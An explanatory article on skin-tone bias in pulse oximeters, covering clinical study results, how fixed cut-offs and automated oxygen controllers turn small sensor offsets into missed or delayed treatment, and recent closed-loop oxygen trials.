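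The skin-tone effect was still in the same direction. Readings were less far below SaO2 in people with dark skin than in people with light skin, as measured by ITA, with a difference of 0.5 points after adjustment. One reading in five was too high, and these readings were more common in people with dark skin and in those with diabetes, high blood pressure, low body temperature or hypoxaemia.

The EquiOx and EXAKT results are consistent once saturation is taken into account. The median saturation in EquiOx was 98%, according to Healio, a range where the EXAKT devices also read too low. An oximeter cannot show more than 100%, so at a true 98% it can be at most two points too high but many points too low. Hendrickson suggested that the differences between skin tones would probably be larger at lower saturations, which could explain why studies of hospital records had found more hidden hypoxaemia.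 Only 14% of the patients had dark skin, and she called for studies with more such patients and more low saturations.

### Low saturations in volunteers, and a manufacturer's trial

Laboratory studies can supply the low saturations that hospital studies lack. Tekwe and colleagues analysed OpenOximetry, a public collection of paired measurements. SpO2 was 90% or more while SaO2 was below 90% in 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% with medium skin and 18.9% with dark skin. After adjustment, the odds of this discrepancy were about three times as high for dark skin as for light skin. SpO2 cut-offs of 88% and 92% gave similar results.

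In these data, the problem was concentrated among the darkest-skinned people, with hardly any difference between light and medium skin. A study that sorts people only into "white" and "non-white" could dilute such an effect. The percentages can't be taken as hospital rates, because low saturations are far more common in laboratory sessions where researchers deliberately lower people's oxygen than on a ward. The collection's first release consisted of such laboratory studies, according to *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data*.

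The most favourable recent result comes from INSPIRE, an intensive-care trial of an oximeter made by the American company Masimo. The trial's registry entry lists Masimo as the sponsor. In October 2025, the company announced findings from the first 50 patients. Sleep Review reports that researchers at the Medical University of South Carolina analysed 80 pairs of readings from 49 of them. ARMS was 1.47 points, and there was no occult hypoxaemia. The median error was −0.2 points on dark skin and −0.9 on light skin, a difference the researchers described as statistically but not clinically significant.

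The low ARMS is encouraging, but the absence of occult hypoxaemia means little in a sample this small. Even if 6% of all such patients had it, a group of 49 would contain no cases about one time in twenty. The sample may also have included very few low SaO2 values for the oximeter to miss. In EXAKT, fewer than 2% of samples were below 88%, and at that rate 80 pairs would include only one or two. The gap of 0.7 points between skin tones is within the range found by Martin and colleagues, who reported false-negative rates at least twice as high with gaps of that size. The full trial, with a planned 502 patients, was still collecting data at the time of the announcement.

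### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from where on the saturation scale each study made its measurements. The gap below is the average error in Black or dark-skinned patients minus the average error in white or light-skinned patients:

| Study | Groups compared | Median saturation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospitals | Black and white | 94% | 1.7 |
| EXAKT | Dark and light skin (ITA) | 96% | 0.6 to 1.5 |
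| EquiOx | Black and white | 98% | about 1 |
| EquiOx | Dark and light skin (ITA) | 98% | 0.5 |

The gap is smaller where the typical saturation is higher, as expected from the wavelength explanation. But the studies also used different devices and patients, so four rows can't establish the trend.

Race is another source of disagreement, because it is only a rough guide to skin colour. Hospitals record race but seldom skin tone, so every study of past records in the systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* had to use race or ethnicity. Across the review's 44 studies, researchers measured the skin tone of only about 1% of participants. Many of those researchers used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification that, according to the review, fails to give valid results for 40% to 60% of people.

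Using race in place of skin color should make the effect of pigment look smaller than it is. Suppose dark skin adds two points to the reading, and 60% of a study's Black patients and 5% of its white patients have dark skin. The average gap between the two groups would then be only 1.1 points. For this reason, the review concludes that studies based on ethnicity may have understated the error.

EquiOx showed the opposite pattern. The gap between Black and white patients was about twice the gap between patients with dark and light skin. Pigment may not be the only cause of the racial difference. Diabetes, vascular disease and poor blood flow also affected the error in EquiOx, and they may be more common or severe in one group than another. Chance may also account for some of the half-point difference, which is small for a sample of 631 patients.

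The estimated error also depends on how skin tone is measured. *Utility of skin tone on pulse oximetry in critically ill patients* (2024) compared eight skin-tone measures with self-reported race. The Monk scale was the most closely related to the oximeter's error, with a difference of 2.4 points between lighter and dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3). Because the interval is wide, the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

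Time gaps between the reading and the blood sample are a less likely explanation for the racial difference. Changes in saturation during that time scatter both groups' errors more widely, but they would create a difference between the groups only if saturation fell more often in Black patients. In the veterans' study, the adjusted difference in occult hypoxaemia was 4.0 points for pairs taken up to ten minutes apart, 3.7 for pairs up to five minutes apart and 4.6 for pairs up to two minutes apart. A separate study of 128,285 simultaneous pairs from 26,603 patients also found more occult hypoxaemia in Black patients, according to The Hospitalist's *Self identified Black patients experience higher rates of occult hypoxemia*.

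Doctors' decisions about whom to test have a larger effect on the reported rates. On an ordinary ward, a doctor orders an arterial sample when something seems wrong, for instance when a patient is breathless despite a good oximeter reading, so records of past samples contain too many patients with hidden hypoxaemia. The veterans' study estimated that Black patients had 573,000 more episodes of hidden hypoxaemia over seven years than if the oximeters had worked as well for them as for white patients. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that untested patients had hidden hypoxaemia as often as tested ones.

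Such selection does not easily explain the difference between Black and white patients, because doctors would have to be better at spotting hidden hypoxaemia in Black patients than in white patients. The veterans' study reported no known evidence that they are. EXAKT and EquiOx largely avoid the problem because intensive care staff routinely take samples from an arterial tube, but all the patients in these studies are seriously ill. Hendrickson reported that the oximeters in EquiOx performed worse than in the laboratory studies that regulators recommend, and more than half of her patients were receiving drugs that narrow the blood vessels.

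Finally, the studies calculate their percentages from different totals. The Michigan letter divided the missed cases by the number of reassuring readings, whereas EXAKT divided them by the number of low SaO2 samples. Only the second rate doesn't depend on how common hypoxaemia is. Suppose an oximeter misses 20% of low saturations on two wards with 1,000 patients each, and every patient without hypoxaemia gets a reassuring reading. If 100 patients on the first ward are hypoxaemic, 20 of its 920 reassuring readings are false, or 2.2%. If 200 are hypoxaemic on the second ward, 40 of its 840 are false, or 4.8%. The Michigan letter's method therefore gives an error rate about twice as high on the second ward, even though the oximeter misses the same share of low saturations on both.

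### What is settled and what depends on the device

The direction of the effect is well established. Thirty of the 44 studies in the systematic review reported that oximeters were more likely to overestimate SaO2 in people with darker skin or from ethnic groups assumed to have it, and only one reported a smaller error in such people. Results agree across volunteer studies, hospital records and bedside studies, which have different weaknesses. EXAKT and EquiOx, which measured skin tone, have since confirmed the direction of the effect.

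Half of the 18 bedside studies in the review found no effect, but most of these were poorly suited to detecting one. The largest had 400 participants, only one of whom was in the dark-skinned group. Another tested 100 dark-skinned patients but had no light-skinned group for comparison, and most of the patients' saturations were above 95%. A third, with 295 emergency patients, found no difference in average error, but the oximeter's signal was unstable in 32% of dark-skinned patients and 11% of light-skinned ones. Most of the others had 50 or fewer participants.

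There is also good evidence that the error grows as saturation falls, although hospital studies contain too few very low values to measure by how much. The average size of the error is less certain. A 2022 meta-analysis, *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, pooled eight studies and found that oximeters read 1.11 percentage points too high on dark skin, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 1.93. The studies included only 221 people with dark skin, and results varied so much between studies that the average may not describe any particular device.

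Differences between devices are large even when the same researchers test them in the same way. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) tested the devices on healthy volunteers. Nine of the 11, according to Martin and colleagues, performed worse in the people with the darkest skin, and five had an ARMS above 3 points. In the review, two manufacturers, Masimo and Medtronic, each analysed their own laboratory data and found no difference related to skin tone. These companies may make better oximeters than the ones in EXAKT. But healthy volunteers have good blood flow, and the companies have an interest in the result.

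The problem can also affect hospital equipment, not just the cheap home devices that EXAKT tested. Martin and colleagues describe a small study of an FDA-approved critical-care oximeter, in which 12 patients supplied 350 pairs, and the device considerably overestimated SaO2 in those with darker skin. The large studies of hospital records cannot show which models are better, because they seldom include which device was used. Only three of the 18 in the review named the make of oximeter, and the veterans' study had no information on brands.

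## Fixed cut-offs: how a small offset becomes a missed diagnosis

A pulse oximeter's average error often differs by only about one percentage point between patients with dark and light skin. A fixed cut-off can turn that into a large difference in who gets treated, because many of the patients it is meant to find have a true saturation only just below it.

### The chance of a miss

Take a rule that acts when the reading r is at or below a cut-off c. The rule misses a patient whose true value x is at or below c if r is above c. Since r = x + b + e, this happens when the random error e exceeds c − x − b:

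P(miss) = P(e > c − x − b)

Without an offset, random error must raise the reading by more than c − x to cause a miss. With a positive offset b, it only has to raise the reading by more than c − x − b.

Suppose the cut-off is 92%, the level at which the NHS told home users to go to an emergency department, and the random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. A patient whose true saturation is 90% will get a reading above the cut-off if the random error exceeds 2 points, or one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. If the oximeter also reads 1.5 points too high, the largest skin-tone gap in EXAKT, the random error only has to exceed half a point, which happens 40% of the time.

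| True saturation x | Misses, b = 0 | Misses, b = 1.5 | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 31% | 60% | 29 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 16% | 40% | 24 | 2.5 |
| 88% | 2.3% | 10.6% | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 86% | 0.13% | 1.2% | 1.1 | 9 |

The difference is largest near the cut-off because the offset changes the outcome only for readings that would otherwise have been up to 1.5 points below 92%. Such readings are common for a patient at 91% and rare for a patient at 86%.

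The ratio grows in the other direction because the normal curve falls by a larger proportion with each standard deviation from the centre. Its height at one standard deviation is 61% of the peak. At two it is 22% of the height at one, and at three it is 8% of the height at two. A fixed shift of 1.5 points therefore multiplies a patient's misses by a larger factor when they lie further out on the curve.

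Suppose a hospital has 100 patients at 91%, 60 at 90% and 20 at 88%. One reading per patient would miss about 41 of them without the offset and 86 with it. Of the 45 extra misses, 29 are among the patients at 91%, who are the least ill, and fewer than two are among those at 88%, for whom a delay is more dangerous. A report that gives only the ratio or only the number of extra misses is incomplete.

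A standard deviation of 2 points is optimistic for a hospital. Al-Halawani and colleagues list a study of surgical patients in which the average error was −0.2 points in white patients and +0.6 in Black patients, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.1. If those errors were normally distributed, the 92% rule would miss a patient whose true saturation is 88% about 25% of the time if the patient is white and about 35% of the time if the patient is Black. The rate for Black patients would be 29% if their standard deviation were also 6.3, so more than half of the gap between the groups comes from the wider spread of errors in Black patients.

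Most wards take many readings, so a patient whom the rule misses once may be caught later. If the random errors were independent, the rule would catch the patient at 91% after an average of 1.4 readings without the offset and 2.5 with it. In a patient who is getting worse, the offset delays the alarm by b divided by the rate of decline, so an offset of 1.5 points delays it by three hours if the decline is half a point an hour. Studies of real patients should therefore find delays as well as misses.

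### Delayed treatment for COVID-19

Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment*, found both a discrepancy in readings between racial and ethnic groups and a delay in identifying patients for treatment. They used records from five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system, where a patient with COVID-19 became eligible for certain drugs once SpO2 fell to 94% or staff started oxygen.

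In 1,216 patients with arterial samples, SpO2 overestimated SaO2 by 1.2 percentage points more in Black patients than in white patients. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these differences and used it to predict SaO2 in other patients. In 1,903 of them, predicted SaO2 reached 94% or less before the oximeter reading did and before they received oxygen.

Among patients in this group whose eligibility staff had not yet recognised, Black patients were recognised at a 29% lower rate than white patients (hazard ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.80), and Hispanic patients at a 23% lower rate. Staff never recognised the eligibility of 451 patients, 247 of them Black. When they did recognise it, the median delay was an hour longer for Black patients than for white patients.

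This is partly circular because it relies on predicted SaO2. For the same SpO2, the model predicts a lower SaO2 for a Black patient than for a white patient, so it will find more Black patients whose need the oximeter has not yet shown. The delay is therefore partly the average offset expressed in hours.

Fawzy and colleagues acknowledged the weakness, and their 2023 study of 186 hospitals used measured SaO2 instead. The extra overestimate was 0.93 points in Black patients and 0.49 in Hispanic patients, according to Healio's *Inaccurate pulse oximetry readings delay COVID-19 therapy for Black patients* (2023). Fawzy, Wu and their co-authors found that, regardless of race, patients whose need for treatment went unrecognised got their drugs later and were more likely to return to hospital after discharge. Unrecognised needs therefore seem to do similar harm to patients of any race, but they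 were more common in Black patients. The researchers found no link between an unrecognised need and death in hospital (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.01) or a longer stay.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* (2023) used records from Sutter Health, a hospital group in northern California. Its oximeters overestimated saturation by one percentage point more in Black patients than in white patients. Among 8,735 adults who came to an emergency department with COVID-19, this difference was associated with a 3.1-percentage-point lower chance of admission and a 4.5-percentage-point lower chance of receiving oxygen. It was also associated with starting dexamethasone 37 minutes later and oxygen more than four and a half hours later. These are associations, and Black and white patients may also have received different care for other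 reasons.

### Oxygen, organ failure and death in intensive care

Staff usually adjust oxygen flow to keep SpO2 within a target range. Each end of that range works as a cut-off, even though oxygen flow is not a yes-or-no decision like a prescription. A patient whose oximeter reads too high will tend to get less oxygen.

In *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients*, Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) studied 3,069 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. At the same blood oxygen saturation measured from an arterial sample (SaO2), the pulse oximeter reading (SpO2) was 0.92 points higher in Black patients than in white patients, and about 0.6 points higher in Asian and Hispanic patients. All three groups received less oxygen through the nasal tube than white patients, by 0.24 to 0.29 litres a minute on average.

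The researchers then added each patient's average gap between SpO2 and SaO2 to the calculation, and race no longer predicted the oxygen flow. They estimated that this gap accounted for a difference of 0.16 litres a minute. The result is consistent with staff following the oximeter. But only 207 of the patients were Black, and according to Harvard Medical School's account of the study, the hospital recorded race, not skin tone.

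*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) examined the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital stays, most of them in intensive care. It defined hidden hypoxaemia as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of 88% or more, and found it in about 7% of Black patients and 5% of white patients. Black patients with an SpO2 of 97% had the same 5% risk of hidden hypoxaemia as white patients with an SpO2 of 94%.

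Patients with hidden hypoxaemia were more likely to die in hospital. Among Black patients, 20.6% of those with it died, compared with 14.7% of those without it. Among white patients, the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. A day after the blood sample, patients with hidden hypoxaemia also had a higher average SOFA score, which measures failure across six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24 (7.2, compared with 6.3 for those without it). Both associations remained after adjusting for age, sex and the SOFA score at the time of the sample.

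These figures do not measure how much harm the oximeter did. Wong and colleagues excluded everyone with an SpO2 below 88%, so they compared patients whose low oxygen was hidden with patients whose oxygen was not low. Low oxygen is dangerous whether or not a device detects it. Isolating the harm from hiding it would require comparing patients with the same low SaO2, some with a reassuring SpO2 and some with a low one. The patients with hidden hypoxaemia also had higher blood lactate before the sample, a sign that they were already sicker.

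### Sleep apnoea and the 4% rule

Some cut-offs apply to a change in the reading instead of its level, such as the 4% rule for sleep apnoea. Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues found that a smaller share of breathing disturbances met this rule in Black participants than in white participants. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, the share was 21% lower in MESA and 20% lower in the Sleep Heart Health Study, two long-running American studies of heart disease and sleep, while heart-rate scores showed no comparable gap.

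Those heart-rate scores were also associated with later cardiovascular events or death in Black participants in both studies, but the oxygen-based scores were not. If the oximeter had been recording a real difference in severity, its scores should have predicted those outcomes at least as well. MDedge's *Standard measure may underestimate OSA in Black patients* reports that Azarbarzin presented an earlier version of the MESA analysis, with 1,955 participants, at a 2023 conference.

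If the oximeter is the cause, its offset must grow as saturation falls, because a constant offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Suppose the offset b rises by 0.15 points for every point that the true saturation x falls. A true fall of 4 points then appears as 3.4, and only a true fall of at least 4.7 points meets the rule. If true falls follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 points, 26% of events meet the rule with a constant offset and 21% with the growing one, a loss of about a fifth, as in the two studies.

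But 0.15 is a steep rate. In the dark-skinned volunteers whom Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus tested in 2005, the offset rose by roughly 0.1 points for each point that saturation fell, and much of that rise occurred at saturations lower than most people with sleep apnoea reach. The display's ceiling of 100% can also make a fall look smaller. With an offset of 3 points, a true fall from 98% to 94% appears as a fall from 100% to 97%, because the display cannot show 101%. Even so, pigment may explain only part of the gap.

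*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (2025) covers 1,354 patients at Boston Medical Center, 774 of them Black, whom staff had assessed under both the 4% rule and a looser one that accepts a fall of 3 points or a brief arousal visible in the brain-wave recording. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays for treatment only under the 4% rule. If the oximeter were missing falls in Black patients, more of them should have qualified under the looser rule alone, but the researchers found no significant difference between racial groups.

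The two findings are compatible, because the Boston researchers counted diagnoses and Azarbarzin's group counted events. A diagnosis requires more than five events an hour. A patient with 30 events an hour who loses a fifth of them still has 24 and keeps the diagnosis, but a patient with six drops to 4.8 and loses it. The Black patients in Boston had more events per hour than any other group, so, as the researchers suggest, few of them may have been close enough to the limit for the offset to affect their diagnosis. The looser rule is also a weak check on the 4% rule, because it relies partly on the same oximeter.

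### How much of the difference comes through the oximeter

In most of these studies, a difference in treatment may have little to do with the oximeter, because Black and white patients differ in age, illness and the care they receive. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the oximeter's contribution in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*. They studied invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. Their data came from 37,222 admissions in eICU, a database of American intensive care units, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, which holds records from the Boston hospital that Gottlieb and colleagues studied.

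The method estimates what would happen to Black patients if their oxygen measurements changed but their age, sex, previous illnesses, laboratory results and other vital signs stayed the same. It replaces each patient's oxygen measurements with those typical of white patients who match on everything else, then predicts the treatment from how doctors treated Black patients with such measurements. The effect through oximetry is the average difference between the outcomes with the original and the replacement measurements.

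The calculation requires models of how treatment depends on the measurements and how the measurements differ between the groups. Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of model so that an error in one has little effect on the result if the other is accurate. Statisticians call this property double robustness.

| Effect through oximetry, Black patients compared with white | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
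| Share of patients ventilated, in percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of ventilation, in hours | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. This pathway reduced the number of Black patients who received ventilation by two to five in every thousand, which Zhang and colleagues call negligible. They suggest that clinicians may make good use of other information when deciding whether to ventilate. They also acknowledge that the bias may act through variables or outcomes they did not include.

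The suggestion is plausible. Putting a tube in someone's windpipe is a drastic step, and a doctor will usually check the patient's breathing, alertness and blood tests first. A nurse adjusting the oxygen has less reason to look beyond SpO2. This could explain why Gottlieb and colleagues found an effect on oxygen flow while the effect on ventilation was so small. Zhang and colleagues give another reason for caution about the earlier result. When they ignored the patients' other measurements, as Gottlieb and colleagues' mediation analysis had largely done, the estimated effect could grow or even reverse.

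Still, a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose one patient in fifty is so near the threshold for ventilation that the decision depends on the oximeter reading, and the offset lowers that patient's chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. The average over all patients then falls by only 0.4 percentage points. The analysis also does not model timing, so a patient who goes on the ventilator six hours late counts the same as one who goes on promptly. And it includes only patients with at least one arterial sample, which leaves out anyone the staff decided not to sample because their SpO2 looked reassuring.

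The oximetry pathway also includes more than the sensor's error. It covers SaO2 and SpO2 themselves as well as the difference between them, so a real difference in oxygen levels between the groups would count as part of the effect. If Black patients had a lower SaO2, that would tend to increase ventilation, while their higher SpO2 readings would tend to reduce it, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

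Finally, the method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other measurements taken after admission. Zhang and colleagues say their estimate would be wrong if one did. Severe pneumonia is an obvious candidate, since it lowers saturation and speeds up breathing. The confidence intervals are narrow because the samples are large, and they don't account for error caused by a mistaken assumption.

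The longer ventilation is harder to explain by a cut-off, because a reading that is too high should make a patient look ready to come off the machine sooner. Late recognition might mean that Black patients are sicker by the time ventilation starts, but the study does not test this. Zhang and colleagues point to reported racial differences in end-of-life care as a possible factor in the Boston data.

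### What is lost when a rule reads SpO2 alone

A human observer can catch a patient whom the oximeter misses. In the worked example, the rule misses a patient at 90% in 16% of cases without the offset and 40% with it. If a nurse catches 70% of those misses in either group by observing the patient's breathing and appearance, the rates fall to about 5% and 12%. The ratio stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 24 percentage points to 7. Patients lose this protection when an automatic rule reads only SpO2, and those with the larger offset lose the most.

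The example assumes that the nurse is equally alert to every patient. Alsan, Einav and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Clinician Behavior When Skin-Tone Affects Test Results*, using data from 3.5 million emergency visits to American veterans' hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They compared Black and white patients with the same SpO2, including those who had no arterial sample taken. Because the oximeter overestimates more on dark skin, the Black patients probably had less oxygen in their blood. Clinicians who allowed for this would have given Black patients more follow-up care than white patients, but Black patients received less. They also received less supplemental oxygen, according to SIEPR's *How a biased medical device is widening the racial health gap*.

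A rule that treated everyone with the same SpO2 alike would have done better for Black patients on this point than the clinicians did, although it would still have passed on the oximeter's error. If the nurse in the example catches 70% of the misses in the group without the offset but only 50% in the group with it, the miss rates fall to 5% and 20%, and the ratio between them rises from 2.5 to about 4. Human judgement can therefore reduce misses in both groups and still widen the relative gap.

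Clinicians who know about the error may behave differently. A doctor at Sutter Health who co-authored the study there told MedTech Dive that awareness of the bias had led to many more Black patients getting a confirmatory blood test. This happened during the pandemic, when the problem was becoming widely known, whereas the veterans' data end in 2018. In Wong and colleagues' data, which run to 2021 at some hospitals, staff took an arterial sample in 5.6% of hospital encounters with white patients and 2.8% of those with Black patients.

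It also takes an arterial sample to reveal the missed diagnosis. If a reading of 95% triggers no action, the patient's record shows a normal reading, and if the patient later deteriorates, the illness itself is the natural explanation. The British medicines regulator once said that it knew of no incidents in which skin colour had affected the use of oximeters in effective care. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* points out that such cases may be hard to identify one patient at a time, because many other factors influence decisions and outcomes.

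## Feedback controllers: automated oxygen, insulin and flight control

Unlike a cut-off rule, a feedback controller keeps adjusting its action to bring the reading to a target, and each adjustment changes the next reading. Some ventilators set a patient's oxygen this way, and some insulin pumps set the insulin dose. If the sensor has an offset, the controller brings the reading to the target but leaves the true value above or below it.

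### How the loop passes on an offset

Suppose a patient's saturation would settle at d without extra oxygen, and each unit of extra oxygen u raises it by G points. Then

x = Gu + d

The simplest controller, called proportional, gives oxygen in proportion to the gap between the target s and the reading. Ignoring random error,

u = K(s − r) = K(s − x − b)

where K is the strength of the response to each point of shortfall. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for x gives

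x = (s − b) · GK/(1 + GK) + d/(1 + GK)

The offset therefore lowers the true saturation by b · GK/(1 + GK) and raises the reading by the remainder, b/(1 + GK). The true saturation falls by half of the offset when GK is 1 and by nine tenths of it when GK is 9.

A proportional controller always stops short of the target, because it gives extra oxygen only while there is a gap. Engineers usually add integral control, which increases u while the reading r is below the target s and reduces it while r is above s. The controller can then settle only when r = s, which means that x = s − b, so the patient's true level is off target by the full offset b.

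The table shows the result for a target of 94%, an offset of 1.5 points and a patient whose saturation would be 84% without extra oxygen:

| Controller | Share of offset passed on | True saturation, b = 0 | True saturation, b = 1.5 | Reading, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% | 84% | 85.5% |
| GK = 1 | 1/2 | 89% | 88.25% | 89.75% |
| GK = 9 | 9/10 | 93% | 91.65% | 93.15% |
| Integral | all | 94% | 92.5% | 94% |

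The more closely a controller holds the reading at its target, the more of the sensor's error it transfers to the patient. Under integral control, the screen shows 94% whether or not the oximeter has an offset, so nobody can detect the error by watching it. A weak controller passes on less of the offset but is no safer, because it corrects only half of the original shortfall and leaves the patient at 88.25%.

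The offset also reduces the oxygen the patient gets. Under integral control u = (s − b − d)/G, so the controller supplies enough to raise saturation by 8.5 points instead of 10, or 15% less oxygen in this simple model. The real reduction may be larger. Lellouche, Delobel and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of Reanimation 2023, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress*, note that raising the SpO2 target by 4 points triples the oxygen flow. If every point multiplies the flow by the same factor, an offset of 1.5 points cuts it by about a third.

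Doctors use the oxygen flow to judge how ill a patient is. The review *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a concern that automatic control may mask a baby's deterioration by supplying more oxygen, and so delay urgent treatment. While the controller holds the reading steady, a rising flow is the main warning sign. If a patient's oximeter reads too high, the controller supplies less oxygen at every stage of the illness, so the flow reaches a worrying level later.

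A lower target increases the error if the offset grows as saturation falls. Suppose the offset b is 1.5 points at a true saturation of 92.5% and rises by 0.1 for each point below that, roughly the rate in the dark-skinned volunteers of 2005. The patient settles at 92.5% with a target of 94%, an error of 1.5 points, and at 88.1% with a target of 90%, common in chronic lung disease, an error of 1.9 points.

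In the equations above, which simplify real patients, a constant offset shifts the level at which the patient settles but does not make the loop unstable. *Virtual Patient Model for Evaluating Automated Inspired Oxygen Control* (Herrmann, da Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tested a ventilator controller on 3.78 million simulated patients, many of them deliberately extreme. The controller worked well against sudden deterioration, cutting the occurrence of prolonged low saturation from 69.8% to 1.5% in one comparison. But the system was more likely to oscillate when the oximeter read 1.5 to 3 points too high and changes in arterial saturation took two to five minutes to reach the finger.

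A plausible reason is that saturation responds more steeply to oxygen when saturation is lower. An oximeter that reads too high keeps the patient's true saturation lower, which makes G larger. A large GK combined with a long delay makes a controller overshoot in both directions. The simulation did not link the offset to skin tone, but the range of offsets it tested overlaps with the gaps that hospital studies have found between Black and white patients.

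### Automated oxygen

An automated oxygen system reads SpO2 continuously. On a ventilator it adjusts the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes, which is 21% in ordinary air. For patients breathing on their own, it adjusts the flow through a mask or nasal tube.

In *Automated closed–loop FiO2 titration increases the percentage of time spent*, Soydan, Ceylan and colleagues (2022) tested a ventilator controller that has been on sale since 2011. It combines proportional and integral control, so in the long run it should pass on the sensor's whole offset. Each of 30 children spent two hours under the controller and two under manual control. The controller made a median of 52 adjustments per child, and the staff made one. SpO2 was in the best range for a median of 96.1% of the time under the controller and 78.4% under manual control.

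Adults show a similar benefit. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (Mól, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 trials with 1,577 participants. In the seven trials that could be pooled for the main outcome, automation increased time within the target range by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.7 to 30.0). Time with low readings fell by about one percentage point, though the evidence for this was weaker. Most trials lasted between a few hours and a day, too short to show an effect on deaths or length of stay. Mól and colleagues consider the safety of these systems uncertain.

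The main outcome in this research is the share of time that SpO2 spends in range, and SpO2 is the very number that the controller adjusts. An offset therefore has almost no effect on the score. Suppose a controller holds the reading at an average of 93%, real swings in saturation have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the target range is 90% to 96%:

| Offset | Average true saturation | Time in range by SpO2 | Time in range by true saturation |
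|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 91.5% | 95% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 50% |

A trial that measured success only by SpO2 would show the same success in all three patients, although the third patient's true oxygen saturation was below the target range half the time.

Some trials also left out the patients in whom the offset is likely to be largest. *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)* (Atakul, Ceylan and colleagues, 2024) tested a controller on 33 children in Turkish intensive care units. The children's SpO2 was in the best range for a median of 95.7% of the time with the controller and 65.6% with manual control. None of them had skin darker than type 4 on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers list this as a limitation and add that pigment might require adjustments even within the range of skin types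 they included.

Three of the eleven authors worked at Hamilton Medical, the ventilator's manufacturer. That is a reason for some caution about the size of the benefit, but an independent trial would have the same problem with its outcome.

### A trial with two oximeters

SAVE-O2 AI, published in August 2026, is larger than any trial in the meta-analysis and includes many more people with dark skin than earlier trials. "AI" here stands for "autonomous oxygen titration intervention". Researchers at four American hospitals assigned 300 adults on low-flow oxygen to usual care or to the O2matic PRO100, a Danish device. American regulators had not cleared the device for sale, according to Kelley (2026), in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*. The device aimed for an SpO2 of 93%, and readings from 90% to 96% counted as in range. Patients on the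 device spent 85% of the time in range, compared with 63% under usual care.

Every patient wore two oximeters, typically one on each hand. A Nonin sensor controlled the device, and the hospital's own oximeter was a Masimo or a Medtronic (Douin, *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*). Automation added 28 percentage points to the time in range as measured by the Nonin, but only 14 as measured by the hospital's oximeter, according to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews (2026).

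The gain may have been smaller on the second sensor because the two oximeters' offsets, b₁ and b₂, differed. An integral controller brings the first reading to s, so the true saturation is s − b₁ and the second oximeter reads s + b₂ − b₁. If b₁ is +2 and b₂ is −2, then when the device holds its own reading at 93%, the patient's true saturation is 91% and the hospital's sensor reads 89%, which counts as out of range. Part of the 28-point gain may therefore come from keeping one sensor's reading steady, including its errors.

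The 14-point gain is better evidence of a real improvement because the controller did not use that sensor. But it doesn't settle the question of skin tone either. The second oximeter's reading depends on the difference between the two sensors' offsets, so if pigment raises both readings by two points, the oximeters will agree even though both read two points too high.

On the Monk scale, 22% of the patients had light skin, 56% medium and 22% dark. Earlier trials of such systems took place outside the United States in mostly light-skinned patients, according to epocrates' *AI titration cut hospital oxygen overshoot by two-thirds* (2026). Automation increased time in range in each skin-tone group. This shows that the controller can hold the reading steady on dark skin, which a weak or noisy signal could have prevented. But Critical Care Reviews points out that the trial did not use arterial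 saturation as a reference and that the skin-tone groups were small.

In one incident, a sleeping patient's oximeter temporarily gave a poor signal, and the oxygen controller raised the flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute. The patient later had a nosebleed. Brief errors have little effect on a slow controller, but any error that outlasts the controller's response time acts like an offset until it ends.

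### The margin that manual control leaves

Most of the improvement in SAVE-O2 AI came from less time with high readings. SpO2 was above 96% for 29% of the time under usual care and 9% of the time with the device. It was below 88% for 3.6% of the time under usual care and 2.0% with the device. epocrates advises doctors to treat time above the target "as a titration failure rather than a safety margin", because trials have linked generous oxygen to higher mortality.

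For a patient whose oximeter reads too high, however, some of that time provides a safety margin. Suppose the oximeter reads 3 points too high and nurses, who worry more about too little oxygen than too much, let the reading average 96%. The patient's true saturation then averages 93%. A controller that holds the reading at 93% lowers true saturation to 90%.

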